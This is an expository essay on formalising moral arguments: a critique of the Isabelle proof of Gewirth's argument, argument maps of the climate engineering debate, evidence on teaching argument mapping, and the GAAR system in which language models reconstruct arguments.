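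1. I act for a purpose, so I regard the purpose as good. "Good" means only that I think it worth achieving, as a burglar thinks it worth getting into a house.
2. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them. Freedom is control over my behaviour by my own unforced choice. Well-being includes life, health, food and whatever else successful action generally requires.
3. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
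4. So I must hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which is to claim a right to them.
5. My being an agent is sufficient reason for this claim.
6. So I must accept that all other agents have the same right.

The right in step 4 is "prudential", meaning it protects my own interest in acting successfully. It becomes a moral right only in step 6. The argument shows that every rational agent must hold that agents have these rights, not that they actually have them.

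Steps 4 and 5 need support. Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019) sets out a proof by contradiction for step 4. Suppose others need not refrain from interfering. Then they may interfere, and I may end up without freedom and well-being, which contradicts my view that I must have them. For step 5, suppose I claimed the right because I am clever. I would then have to admit that I would lose it if I became less clever. But I would still be an agent, and every agent has to claim the right.

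### Definitions and added assumptions

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, formalised the argument in Isabelle. They combined a logic of obligation, which can express that one thing ought to be the case given another, with David Kaplan's theory of words such as "I" and "now". In their version, a context consists of a speaker and a world, and a sentence is a priori if it is true in every context. A standard example is "I am here now", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been elsewhere.

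| Notion | Treatment in Isabelle |
|---|---|
| Agent | Someone who acts on some purpose |
| Good | An undefined relation between an individual and a purpose. If I act on a purpose, it is good for me, and so is whatever I need for a good purpose |
| Freedom and well-being | An undefined property that everyone needs for every purpose, and that everyone could have and could lack |
| Interference | Somebody interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it cannot come about in any situation that is still open |
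| Claim right | I have a right to something if it ought to be the case that nobody interferes with my having it |

To complete the proof, they added three assumptions:

- **Essential agency.** Anyone who is an agent is one a priori, and so counts as an agent in every context.
- **Obligatory goods.** If something is possible, then it ought to be the case, given that it is a priori good for somebody.
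- **Freedom to comply.** If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be open, in the sense that it can still come about. (Their own phrase is "ought implies ought to can".)

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, also count the account of interference among the premises that Gewirth left implicit. The complete proof, in *Theory GewirthArgument*, runs like this:

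| Step | Assumptions cited |
|---|---|
| I act on a purpose, so it is good for me | Acting on a purpose makes it good for me; **essential agency** |
| I need freedom and well-being for every purpose | The assumption about what everyone needs |
| My freedom and well-being are a necessary good | What I need for a good purpose is good; **obligatory goods**; I could have freedom and well-being |
| I ought to have them | **Obligatory goods**; I could have them and could lack them |
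| It ought to be open to me to have them | **Freedom to comply** |
| It ought to be the case that nobody interferes | The account of interference |
| I have a claim right to them | The definition of a right |

A laptop verifies all of this in under a second. The proof doesn't need essential agency, because the first step already follows from the assumption that acting on a purpose makes that purpose good for me, and no later step uses the first. The theorem has the form "if I am an agent, I have a right to freedom and well-being", but the proof never uses the assumption that I am an agent. The same axioms therefore imply that every individual has this right, including those that never act, which is odd for an argument that is supposed to start from action.

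### A premise that proves too much

The cause is the premise about obligatory goods. In symbols, it states that for every individual *a* and every state of affairs φ,

◇φ → O(φ | "φ is good for *a*" is a priori).

Here ◇φ means that φ is possible, and O(φ | σ) means that φ ought to be the case given σ. The premise implies that everything possible is a priori good for everyone, although it seems to state only what follows if something is a necessary good. In this logic, nothing can be obligatory given an impossible condition. The condition here, that something is a necessary good, concerns all contexts at once, so it is either true in every world or false in every world. If it were false, it would be impossible, and the obligation that the premise asserts couldn't exist, so the condition has to be true.

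The rest of the proof then works for anything a person could either have or lack, so it proves that I have a right to freedom and well-being, a right to lack them, and a right to rule the country.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked that their axioms are consistent, since contradictory axioms would entail anything. The countermodel finder Nitpick found a model with one context, one individual and two worlds. It needs at least two worlds because the individual must be able to have well-being and to lack it. Before they added those two requirements, one world was enough.

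A single model proves that the axioms are consistent, but not that they are plausible. One can describe a suitable model by hand, with two worlds and one individual, who has well-being in one world and lacks it in the other. Everything in this model is good, and everything that is possible but not necessary is obligatory, including both having and lacking well-being. This is absurd as a picture of morality, but it isn't contradictory, because the logic combines two obligations only if one can meet both. With only one individual, the model also can't represent one person harming another.

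### Is the premise needed?

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call obligatory goods "the weakest implicit premise we could come up with so far". They rejected a stronger version that would cover all goods instead of only a priori ones. That comparison doesn't show that the premise is necessary as well as sufficient, because there may be a weaker one they didn't think of.

There is such a premise. If something is a priori good for somebody, and it could either be or not be the case, then it ought to be the case. The original premise implies this one, since it makes everything that could go either way obligatory. The new premise doesn't imply the original, because it leaves open that many possible things aren't good for anyone.

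The theorem still follows, and its proof now uses Gewirth's own steps. Suppose I am an agent. By essential agency, I am an agent in every context, so in every context I have some purpose that is good for me. I need freedom and well-being to achieve it, so they are good for me in every context, and hence a priori. By the new premise I ought to have them, and the remaining steps are the same as before. It no longer follows that I have a right to be without freedom and well-being.

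However, the formal argument still needs some premise that leads from goods to obligations. If we delete the obligatory goods axiom without replacing it, all the other axioms hold in a simple countermodel where nothing is obligatory and nobody has any rights. So the argument needs a premise about what ought to be the case, although Gewirth would say that this "ought" is only prudential at first.

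Freedom to comply can't simply be deleted either. If there are two worlds, one in which I have well-being and one in which I don't, and both always remain open, then nobody can interfere with my well-being. In this logic, what is guaranteed can't be obligatory, so non-interference isn't obligatory and I have no right to well-being.

The published theory includes repeated consistency checks but no tests of this kind for the added premises. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), on Gödel's ontological argument for the existence of God, shows that such tests are feasible. It reports which postulates each proof uses and gives countermodels found by Nitpick.

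### From my right to everyone's right

The theorem has two versions. The weak one, from October 2018, is that every agent can truly say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". Ann can say this about herself and Bob about himself, but it doesn't follow that Ann has to respect Bob's right. The strong version, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added in April 2019, is that every agent can truly say "*every* agent has a right to freedom and well-being". This commits Ann to the view that nobody, including her, ought to interfere with Bob's freedom and well-being. Gewirth needs the strong version for his conclusion, and it implies the weak one.

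*Theory GewirthArgument* notes that the generalisation from "I" to everyone is purely logical and involves no universal moral principle. The proof of the strong version is indeed almost identical to that of the weak one, with an arbitrary individual in place of the speaker. But it is this easy only because obligatory goods already applies to everyone. The "ought" in that premise doesn't belong to anyone in particular. If Bob's well-being is a necessary good for Bob, then it ought to be the case, and this is as true when Ann says it as when Bob does. Someone who thinks that Bob's needs give a reason only to Bob would reject the premise. (The weaker premise has the same feature.)

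A different logic, such as a logic of agency, could keep track of who ought to do what. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) summarises the Gewirth formalisation and leaves versions that use logics of agency to future work.

### What philosophers had already objected

Bernard Williams attacked step 4 in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Deryck Beyleveld, the main defender of Gewirth's argument, sets out Williams's objections and answers them in *Williams' False Dilemma* (2013). Williams accepts that if being an agent is enough to give me a right, it gives everybody else one too, but he denies that I have to claim a right at all. My need for freedom gives me a reason to demand that others leave me alone, and theirs gives them a reason to demand the same of me, but neither demand is automatically a reason for the person who receives it.

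Beyleveld replies that the argument isn't based on what agents happen to want. To understand what it is to be an agent, I have to accept that I ought to do what my purposes require or else give them up. So, simply because I am an agent, I ought to defend the conditions of my agency unless I am willing to lose them. Any other agent has the same reason to defend theirs. Beyleveld concludes that I have to recognise the other person's will as the authority over what happens to the conditions of their agency. This shows that I can't regard my claim as better founded than theirs. Someone could still doubt this if they think a claim can be well founded without giving other people a reason to comply.

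Williams also objected that if wanting freedom gave me a right to it, I would also have a right to the success of all my particular projects. Beyleveld agrees that this would be absurd, but denies that the right to freedom comes from wanting it. Yet the original axiom about obligatory goods does imply a right to the success of every project that could either succeed or fail.

Williams's third objection is that I don't have to make any rule. I can want others not to interfere while holding that interference is neither permitted nor forbidden. This blocks the proof by contradiction for step 4, which moves from "it is not the case that others ought to refrain" to "others may interfere". The formalisation avoids the problem by deriving the right differently. It also settles by definition whether a prudential right is a genuine right, since it uses the same "ought" throughout. Gewirth argues in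 *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights* that prudential rights are real claim rights, with corresponding duties for others.

Freedom to comply, the principle that one ought to be free to do what one ought to do, matches an objection that Colin Davies published in 1975. Suppose Albert takes away what Brenda needs to defend her well-being. She can no longer defend it, and since "ought" implies "can", Albert can conclude that her obligation to defend it has lapsed, without admitting that he ought to have left her alone. Only the stronger principle, freedom to comply, rules this out. Beyleveld answers that Albert has to treat Brenda's defence of her well-being as subject to her will alone, so he can't coherently make it subject to his will too. This answer depends on the earlier reply to Williams, so it won't persuade anyone who rejected that reply.

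Gewirth was aware of the stronger principle. Beyleveld traces his main argument for step 4 to it, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller quote a version of it from the same part of *Reason and Morality*. Formalising the argument made the principle explicit and exact, but critics and defenders were already arguing about it.

Essential agency bears on a different dispute. It implies that anyone who counts as an agent from their own standpoint also counts as one from mine. But I can't be certain that anyone else is an agent, because I can observe only their behaviour. Beyleveld argues in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld* that I should take precautions, because treating an agent as a non-agent violates the principle, while treating a non-agent as an agent doesn't. The formalisation avoids this problem by assuming essential agency.

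David Enoch objects that a principle agents must accept may still not bind them unless they have an independent reason to care about being agents. No axiom corresponds to this objection. Beyleveld replies that asking for such a reason is incoherent, because anyone who asks is already reasoning as an agent. A proof assistant can't settle this dispute, since it concerns what follows from the theorem rather than how to prove it.

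### What the machine contributed

Critics had found the two most disputed steps decades before anyone used Isabelle. Formalising the argument established a complete list of assumptions from which the conclusion follows, which neither the critics nor Gewirth's defenders had done. It also required decisions that prose can leave open. For example, the formal account of interference implies that if an earthquake makes my well-being impossible, somebody has interfered with it.

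Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that they revealed and fixed some minor issues, and that they did not aim to defend Gewirth's theory. "Minor" understates the problem with the obligatory goods premise, which is the only one that creates obligations and, as published, creates far too many. This flaw is easy to demonstrate because the premise is written in a formal language, but their checks were not designed to find it.

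The flaw would matter if anyone relied on the proof. Kornai and colleagues suggest that an AI able to carry out the proof might behave safely out of logical necessity. But an AI could verify every step and still be free to ignore the conclusion if it rejected obligatory goods. If it accepted the published axioms, it could also derive a right to rule the country.

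## What does an argument map show that a single proof does not?

The Isabelle proof includes neither Williams's objections to Gewirth nor Beyleveld's replies. A proof derives one conclusion from one set of premises and leaves out objections to those premises. An argument map can include them because it is a diagram of a whole debate, with arrows showing which arguments support or attack which claims.

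One large argument map covers the moral debate about climate engineering, which is large-scale technical intervention to offset global warming. Some methods would reflect sunlight, for instance by spraying sulphur particles into the upper atmosphere, and others would take carbon dioxide out of the air. In 2006 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen called for research into the sulphur method, and a long debate followed. *Ethical Aspects of Climate Engineering* (Betz and Cacean 2012), written for the German research ministry, maps more than a hundred arguments from this debate.

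### How to draw a map

The work has three steps.

1. Collect the texts and find the arguments in them.
2. Rewrite each argument as premises and a conclusion, and add the unstated premises that it needs to be valid.
3. Draw the arrows. One argument supports another if its conclusion is among the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion denies one of those premises.

On a map of the debate about Singer's essay, the drowning child case would support the principle about preventing bad things. John Arthur's point that fashionable clothes can matter morally would attack the premise that people can give them up without losing anything significant.

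Writing out an argument's premises, the second step, can change which arrows are drawn in the third. One argument in the climate debate is that deploying a technology is wrong as long as nobody can reliably predict its side effects. Critics reply that we never fully foresee the consequences of any action. This reply doesn't seem to deny any of the premises Betz and Cacean wrote out for the argument, which are about risky technologies for which research can't rule out catastrophe. A rough map would still have had an arrow from the reply to the argument, because the reply sounds like a good one. Betz and Cacean reconstructed only some of the arguments in this detail and sketched the rest in a sentence or two, so many of their arrows are provisional.

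A map also doesn't establish whether any premise is true, because it contains only if-then claims. Counting the arrows doesn't establish which claims are true either, since a thesis with ten arguments in its favour can be false, and an attack with an absurd premise need not defeat the argument it targets.

### The case for research

The central thesis is that research into climate engineering ought to start immediately. There are about a dozen methods, and an argument may be strong for one and weak for another. Betz and Cacean therefore left two blanks in each argument, one for the method and one for the kind of research. A reader has to fill in both before judging any premise.

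The main justification of the thesis needs three further theses:

- **Readiness.** The technology should be ready for use at some future time.
- **Side effects.** The side effects of the research are negligible compared with having the technology ready.
- **No alternatives.** There is no better way to have the technology ready in time than to start research now.

The argument also assumes that the research will probably succeed, and that people ought to pursue a worthwhile goal by effective means if those means have negligible side effects and no better ones exist. Betz and Cacean found that hardly anybody in the debate states this argument. They inferred it from what people were attacking and defending.

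They call the three theses jointly sufficient and individually necessary for the duty to do research. The claim of necessity resembles a reversal. It uses a second principle, which permits research aimed at readiness only under certain conditions, including that readiness outweighs the side effects. But this condition doesn't require the side effects to be negligible, as the thesis on the map does. Suppose research would slow emission cuts a little, and a ready technology would be worth ten times what was lost. The side effects would not be negligible, but the principle would allow the research because readiness outweighs them. A supporter of research could therefore defend a weaker thesis than the one on the map, if they adjusted the principle about means and goals to match.

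### The attacks on the three theses

The main argument against the thesis about side effects is that seven possible or probable harms of research outweigh all its benefits. The best known is that governments will cut emissions less if they expect a technical solution. For example, research money may create lobby groups that oppose emission cuts, or use up funds that could have paid for them. The other harms include the risks that companies end up controlling the technology, that one country deploys it alone, and that large field tests amount to deployment. Defenders reply that nobody knows how much research would affect emission cuts, and that research and emission cuts can coexist. Betz and Cacean leave open whether these replies succeed, because they didn't reconstruct the argument about emission cuts in full.

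Every justification of research on the map needs some version of the thesis that there are no alternatives to research, yet people in the debate hardly discuss it. This is easy to miss when reading the articles one at a time. One of the very few objections comes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who argues that it is a waste to prepare now for an intervention fifty years away, since it will rely on technology that doesn't exist yet. Others suggest an international moratorium, but this is an alternative only for people who want research to prevent hasty deployment or encourage emission cuts, not for those who want the technology ready.

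Most of the debate is about whether to have the technology ready. Supporters argue that climate engineering is cheaper and easier than cutting emissions, that the world can't bring carbon dioxide down to a safe level without it, and that it may one day be the lesser evil. Opponents point out that stopping deployment abruptly would cause rapid and catastrophic warming. They also argue that the effects would differ unfairly between regions, that countries might fight over control of the climate, and that the idea is hubris. Many of these objections are meant to show that deployment would be wrong in any case, which would leave no reason to have the technology ready.

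The argument from the lesser evil, slightly shortened, runs:

1. We may one day face a situation without usable probability forecasts, in which the worst possible outcome of not deploying the technology is catastrophic and clearly more severe than the worst possible outcome of deploying it.
2. If there are no usable probability forecasts and the worst possible outcome is catastrophic, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
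3. So we may one day face a situation in which we should deploy the technology.
4. If so, the technology should be ready, unless there are weightier moral reasons against having it ready.
5. There are no such reasons.

Conclusion: the technology should be ready for use at some future time.

Opponents of deployment also use premise 2. They argue that deployment might worsen even the most catastrophic effects of climate change. The worst outcome would then be one in which people deployed the technology, so the same principle forbids deployment. The map shows that both sides can accept the same cautious principle and disagree about whether research could ever rule out that deployment makes the worst case worse. Opponents say it couldn't, because the climate is too complex, people make mistakes over the decades, and only a full-scale trial would show whether the method works. Someone who read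 only one of the two arguments might miss this factual disagreement and think that caution settles the question.

Betz and Cacean also reconstruct this point as a direct objection to premise 1, but one step in that reconstruction doesn't follow. Their premises imply that the worst outcome of deployment can't be better than the worst outcome without it. They conclude that it is clearly worse, although the two could be equally bad. A proof assistant would have rejected this step, but the mistake is harmless because the next step needs only the weaker claim.

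### Testing a position for coherence

Betz and Cacean consider the coherence test perhaps the most important use of a map in policy advice. Accepting an argument means accepting all its premises and its conclusion, while rejecting it means holding that at least one premise is false, without having to say why. Anyone who takes a position must accept what follows from the claims they accept and reject the direct objections to those claims. The objections are meant to be valid, so anyone who denies an objection's conclusion has to deny at least one of its premises.

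One of their sample positions concerns a method that sprays particles into the lower atmosphere, so that clouds over the ocean reflect more sunlight. A supporter wants to develop it at once because it costs less than cutting emissions and doesn't require people to change how they live. This supporter accepts the main justification of research and the arguments from cost and ease. They must then reject the following:

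| What the supporter must reject | Reason |
|---|---|
| The ban on research and every argument for it, such as that research needs the informed consent of all those it may affect | It contradicts the duty to do research |
| The objections that the method leaves the oceans acidic, has hidden costs, and doesn't make up for the harm that emitters do to others | They attack the argument from cost |
| The view that cutting emissions is preferable, and the arguments for it, such as that polluters should solve the problems they cause | The supporter thinks that climate engineering is the better option |
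| The objection that research will weaken emission cuts | It presupposes that cutting emissions is preferable |
| Every argument that deployment is wrong, and the warnings about weapons and climate wars | They attack readiness |
| The argument that the seven harms outweigh the benefits | It attacks the thesis about side effects |
| The proposal to postpone research | It attacks the thesis that there are no alternatives |

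Defenders of climate engineering research can remain neutral about the lesser evil. They also don't have to show that research leaves emission cuts unaffected. If climate engineering is the better option, they can say that slower cuts aren't a harm.

Betz and Cacean point out that this also rebuts the argument from the seven harms, because one of the seven is no longer a harm, which makes a premise false. That seems too easy, since an opponent could delete that harm and argue that the remaining six outweigh the benefits, and the supporter would need a new answer. A position can therefore pass the test only relative to the arguments somebody has put on the map.

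The test can also be too strict. Another sample position opposes developing the sulphur method. According to Betz and Cacean, an opponent who accepts the principle about means and goals must reject one of the three theses behind the main justification. But the opponent could accept all three and deny that the research will succeed. An earlier version of the map, Betz and Cacean's *The Moral Controversy about Climate Engineering* (2011), shows the premise that the research will succeed as a separate thesis and includes the objection that developing the technology may be physically impossible.

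Other coherent positions are less obvious. For example, someone can think that fertilising the ocean to absorb carbon dioxide would be wrong and still want research into it, to expose its risks before anyone tries it. The test doesn't determine which coherent position to adopt, and Betz and Cacean say that ethics can't either.

### How to weigh side effects

Nearly every argument about the consequences of climate engineering depends on how to weigh side effects against each other. Some effects are certain, others probable, and others merely possible, but nobody in the debate has worked out how to compare them, such as a certain small loss with a possible catastrophe.

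Many arguments move from a single effect, such as the danger of abrupt warming, to the conclusion that deployment is wrong. They are valid only with a further, unstated premise that no weightier moral reasons count on the other side, and this premise contains the whole comparison. In the argument from the seven harms, the comparison is explicit, but it is made in one premise, that the harms clearly outweigh everything good about the research. Anyone who can already judge that premise learns little from the conclusion.

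The cautious principle in the argument from the lesser evil is one possible rule for such comparisons. It applies only when there are no usable probabilities, and philosophers have disagreed about it since at least the 1970s, when John Rawls and John Harsanyi debated it.

The map is more helpful for other premises. Betz and Cacean separate arguments whose moral premises are unlikely to find general agreement, such as the religious ones, from arguments that combine widely shared principles with disputed facts. They admit that this classification is partly subjective. Policy can change some of the facts. For example, whether research weakens emission cuts depends partly on the laws governing it, so lawmakers can use the map to look for rules that would make an objection's premises false.

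### Does mapping improve people's understanding?

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a twelve-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion. The students practised at least ten hours a week and received detailed written feedback. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 students took the seminar. The control group was 56 other first-year students, many of whom had been interested in the seminar but hadn't got a place.

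Both groups took a logical reasoning test from the American law school admission exam at the start and end of the term. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the control students 0.5 more. The reported effect size is 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.04), which is roughly the difference between the two gains divided by the standard deviation of the gains.

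In a second comparison, a grader scored 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a philosophy lecture course, without knowing who had written them. Both groups wrote on the same readings and topics. The seminar students understood the arguments better and presented them more accurately. The effect size for the overall score was 0.87, but the interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48, because there were so few essays.

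For comparison, Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a meta-analysis of critical thinking courses, which found an average effect of 0.30 in 128 randomised experiments and 0.33 in 361 studies without random assignment. The seminar's effect looks more than twice as large, partly because of how it is calculated. The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, and students with lower scores tended to improve more. After adjusting for this, Cullen and colleagues found an advantage of 1.5 questions. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the starting scores, 4.1, gives an effect of about 0.37, a little above both averages.

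The study wasn't randomised, because students had to enrol in the usual way. The control students had no comparable training without diagrams, so the study can't separate the effect of drawing maps from that of small classes, hard texts and weekly feedback. Cullen and colleagues were already running laboratory experiments comparing diagrams with prose. They also mention recent studies of mapping that found only slight improvements on the same law school test. Seven years later, Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025), in *Charting the Field*, still thought researchers needed to bring the evidence on mapping together.

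Even if the effect is real, it may not apply to maps made by an AI system. The Princeton students drew their own maps, and Cullen and colleagues chose the method partly because earlier research suggests that people learn from producing explanations themselves. Someone who receives a finished map skips that work. The law school test measures how well people understand the structure of an argument, and a machine could take over much of that task. The researchers didn't test whether students became better at judging whether a moral premise is true.

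### Should experts give only conditional advice?

Betz and Cacean leave the premises open because they think elected politicians should choose the goals in a democracy. In their view, an ethics adviser should therefore say only which measures follow from which moral assumptions and forecasts. The proposal for conditional moral results gives this role to an AI system instead of a human expert.

Many philosophers of science doubt that experts can keep values out of their advice in this way. If toxicologists wrongly judge dioxins harmless below a certain dose, people fall ill, and if they wrongly judge them harmful, regulators close useful businesses for nothing. In *For Values in Science*, Brown sets out an argument by the philosopher Heather Douglas as premises and a conclusion. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, so they ought to consider the foreseeable consequences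 of being wrong. When a mistake could harm people, considering its consequences requires moral judgement. Moral values therefore legitimately influence which findings scientists accept.

Betz answered this kind of argument in 2013. Instead of saying whether the dose is harmless, scientists can report a range of possibilities, or report what the data show if one accepts a certain risk of error. The value judgement is then in the "if" clause, where politicians can see it and change it. A claim that is qualified enough becomes as certain as an everyday fact, such as that coal burns.

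Brown collects several replies. A qualified claim can still be wrong, since a scientist who puts the probability of harm at 70 percent may be mistaken about the probability. Scientists also make many choices before they reach any result, such as which model to use or how to read ambiguous data, and there are too many to hand over to politicians. Finally, a very cautious statement may be certain but useless. How much certainty to give up for a more informative answer depends on what is at stake, so it is a question of values. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists who retreat to heavily qualified claims are avoiding their responsibility to offer their judgement.

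Some positions fall in between. Frank's *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that scientists can leave the value judgements to others where their methods add little uncertainty and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate what they say. Stamenkovic (2024) would combine Betz's approach with Sven Ove Hansson's proposal to keep established science separate from other claims that people may act on.

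These criticisms don't affect the inference in a conditional moral result, because if a proof assistant has checked that the premises entail the conclusion, there is almost no risk of error left to weigh. They do apply to the factual premises and to the choice of what to put on the map. For example, Betz and Cacean assumed that nobody could seriously claim to have reliable probabilities for the effects of climate engineering, so they based several arguments on the cautious principle about worst outcomes. A reader who trusts rough probabilities can reject the premise that no probabilities are available, but the map has no worked-out argument that uses them.

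Betz and Cacean also added arguments that nobody had yet made about climate engineering, including two religious ones derived from church statements on other subjects. This was generous to religious readers, who might otherwise have found their view missing from the map. But they were also judging which views deserve a place in the debate, and a language model that drafts such a map has to do the same.

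## How well do language models state and check the premises of moral arguments?

Betz and Cacean wrote out the premises of only some of the hundred-odd arguments on their climate map and sketched the rest. A language model could do this for every argument in a debate, if its reconstructions are good enough. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system for the task called GAAR, short for Generalized Automatic Argument Reconstruction. (Betz is one of the colleagues.) It works in six steps:

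1. A language model looks for fallacies in the argument.
2. The model rewrites the argument as premises and a conclusion, and adds unstated premises.
3. The model translates these into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for words such as "every", "and" and "if".
4. A solver tests whether the premises entail the conclusion. If they don't, the model goes back to step 2. If they do, the solver deletes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses.
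5. The model translates the remaining formulas back into English, so that the wording matches what the solver checked.
6. The model judges whether the result is faithful to the original, meaning that it is accurate, leaves out nothing essential and contains nothing unnecessary. If it falls short, the model returns to step 2 with comments.

### From contraception to abortion

Ryu and colleagues show each step for a short argument that we should allow abortion. Its premises are that we allow contraception, that abortion is in effect no different because it also prevents a potential human being from developing, and that the morning-after pill makes the analogy even closer.

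The model's first version had six premises, two of which were general moral principles. One was that whatever prevents the development of a potential human being has the morally relevant property. The other was that if two things have this property and we allow the first, we should allow the second. The solver found the argument valid and deleted the premise about the morning-after pill, which the proof didn't use. But the model then rejected the version as unfaithful, because the principles were too general and would also cover celibacy. It tried again and accepted this, slightly shortened:

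1. We allow contraception.
2. Contraception prevents the development of a potential human being.
3. Abortion prevents the development of a potential human being.
4. If both do so, they are relevantly similar in this respect.
5. If they are relevantly similar in this respect and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion.

Conclusion: we should allow abortion.

The second version is more faithful, since the original argument probably wasn't meant to endorse the general principles, but it is less useful to someone who wants to judge the premises. Readers could test the general principles on other cases. Forced sterilisation, for example, also prevents the development of potential human beings, so the principles imply that anyone who allows contraception should allow it too, which is a good reason to reject them. Celibacy is a poor test because people do allow it. Premise 5 in the final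 version covers only contraception and abortion, so no other case can refute it. A reader who doubts that the two are alike learns only that they must reject premise 4 or premise 5, depending on what they take "relevantly" to mean.

The model rated the final version as complete, but that version omits the morning-after pill. The original uses the pill as an intermediate case, which might persuade someone who finds the direct comparison with abortion far-fetched.

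### A premise that makes any argument valid

Most everyday arguments aren't valid as people state them. GAAR's standard repair is to add the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". For premises *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ and a conclusion *c*, the added premise is

(*p*₁ and … and *p*ₙ) → *c*.

Any argument, however bad, becomes valid if you add the premise that its conclusion is true if its other premises are. For example, "Bananas are yellow, so the death penalty is wrong" becomes valid if you add "If bananas are yellow, the death penalty is wrong." Validity alone therefore shows very little about a reconstruction. When Ryu and colleagues removed their system's faithfulness test, every reconstruction was still valid, but a judge preferred these reconstructions to the full system's in only 25 percent of comparisons, excluding ties.

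The connecting premise is the weakest addition that makes the argument valid, because every other such addition entails it. Given the stated premises, it is also equivalent to the conclusion. Together with the stated premises it implies the conclusion, and the conclusion implies it, at least when "if" is read as the material conditional, as it is in a solver. In reverse mathematics this is called a reversal, but here it is uninformative, because the connecting premise contains only what the argument lacked. Someone who is sure of the stated premises but doubts the conclusion has to doubt the connecting premise exactly as much.

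One example in GAAR's dataset is a defence of animal experiments from a handbook for debaters. Its stated premises are that the experiments have led to many medical breakthroughs, that nothing else could have done so, and that animals share their basic biology with humans. GAAR adds that if all this is true, the experiments save human lives, and that if they save human lives, we should not ban all animal testing. The last premise contains the whole moral case, and readers can test it only by asking whether the lives saved justify animal testing, which is the question under debate. Singer's principle about preventing bad things is also a conditional, but readers can test it on drowning children and on theft.

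GAAR treats the handbook's argument for the opposite side the same way. It combines the claims about torture, innocence and the capacity for pain into a premise that if they are all true, vivisection is morally wrong. This reconstruction is also valid. The two conclusions don't formally conflict, because one is that vivisection should be banned and the other is that we shouldn't ban *all* animal testing. Anyone who wants to put both arguments on one map must first make their wording consistent.

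Still, the device makes the gap in an argument visible. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, give the example "The lawn is wet, therefore it rained". Someone who replies that the sprinkler was on all night accepts the premise but disputes the step to the conclusion. Their system draws this objection as an arrow pointing at another arrow. In a GAAR reconstruction, they would deny the connecting premise that if the lawn is wet, it rained.

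Pirozelli and colleagues warn that a model asked for unstated premises may produce trivial ones, which someone then has to filter out. This filtering would need care for moral arguments, because a conditional that looks trivial may be the only premise anyone disputes.

Whether GAAR repairs an argument depends on how the model classifies it in the first step. One argument in the dataset runs: if there were no objective moral absolutes, cultures would disagree widely about morality; they do disagree widely; so there are no objective moral absolutes. This is invalid, because cultures could also disagree widely if there were moral absolutes and many cultures had got them wrong. The language model GPT-5.2 had inserted the error deliberately, and the reconstruction correctly leaves the argument invalid. But a charitable reader could take the same sentences as an inference to the best explanation.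 GAAR supplies a connecting premise for inferences of that kind, which would make the argument valid but leave the added premise open to debate.

GAAR also doesn't always produce a minimal premise set. In an argument against mandatory vaccination, four premises list drawbacks of the policy, and a fifth connects them to the conclusion that we should reject it. Two more premises are that Dr Anthony Fauci opposes forcing people into medical procedures in a free society, and that if he does, we should reject the policy. Each group entails the conclusion on its own, so the solver keeps both. A reader who dismisses the appeal to Fauci, another planted fallacy, might think they had refuted the argument, even though the first five premises still entail the conclusion.

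### How good the reconstructions are

Ryu and colleagues compared GAAR with its predecessor, AAR, and with language models simply asked for a reconstruction. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AAR to analyse peer reviews of AI papers. GAAR and AAR both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning.

| Method | Valid reconstructions | Comparisons on faithfulness won against GAAR, without ties |
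|---|---|---|
| GAAR | 100% | – |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, very high reasoning effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |

GAAR's perfect score for validity is mostly a result of its design, since the system sends a draft back if the solver rejects it. The scores for direct prompting are more informative. Even the best model left a gap between premises and conclusion in about one case in five, and a solver can easily catch such gaps. In faithfulness, GPT-5.2 scored almost the same as GAAR. AAR did much worse because it was designed for deductive arguments without fallacies, and it often distorted other kinds to make them fit.

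No solver can measure faithfulness, because the original argument is in ordinary prose, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 also served as the judge. A human expert agreed with 89 percent of a sample of its verdicts. An expert also found that 207 of 209 translations into logic were correct, but this only shows that the formulas match the model's own list of premises. A correct translation will still misrepresent the original argument if the list does.

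Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to build Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments and their reconstructions. Some of the arguments come from debating handbooks, a debate website and a *New York Times* column, but GPT models wrote more than half. A reconstruction has about eight premises on average, and about 41 percent of these are unstated in the original argument. The share is lower for the arguments that GPT models wrote and higher for those in the handbooks. In the 2010 handbook edition, 52 percent are unstated, so the model that did the reconstruction supplied more than half of the premises a reader would have to judge.

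Ethics, philosophy and religion together form one of the four most common topics in the dataset, after economics, politics and law. The published scores for validity and faithfulness cover all topics together, so they are evidence that models can reconstruct a mixture of arguments that includes many moral ones, but we can't tell from them whether the moral ones are harder. More expensive models generally gave better reconstructions. The best came from running GAAR on GPT-5.2, which cost more than four times as much as using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models tested are about a year old, so current models would probably do better still.

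### Can a model write new proofs in moral philosophy?

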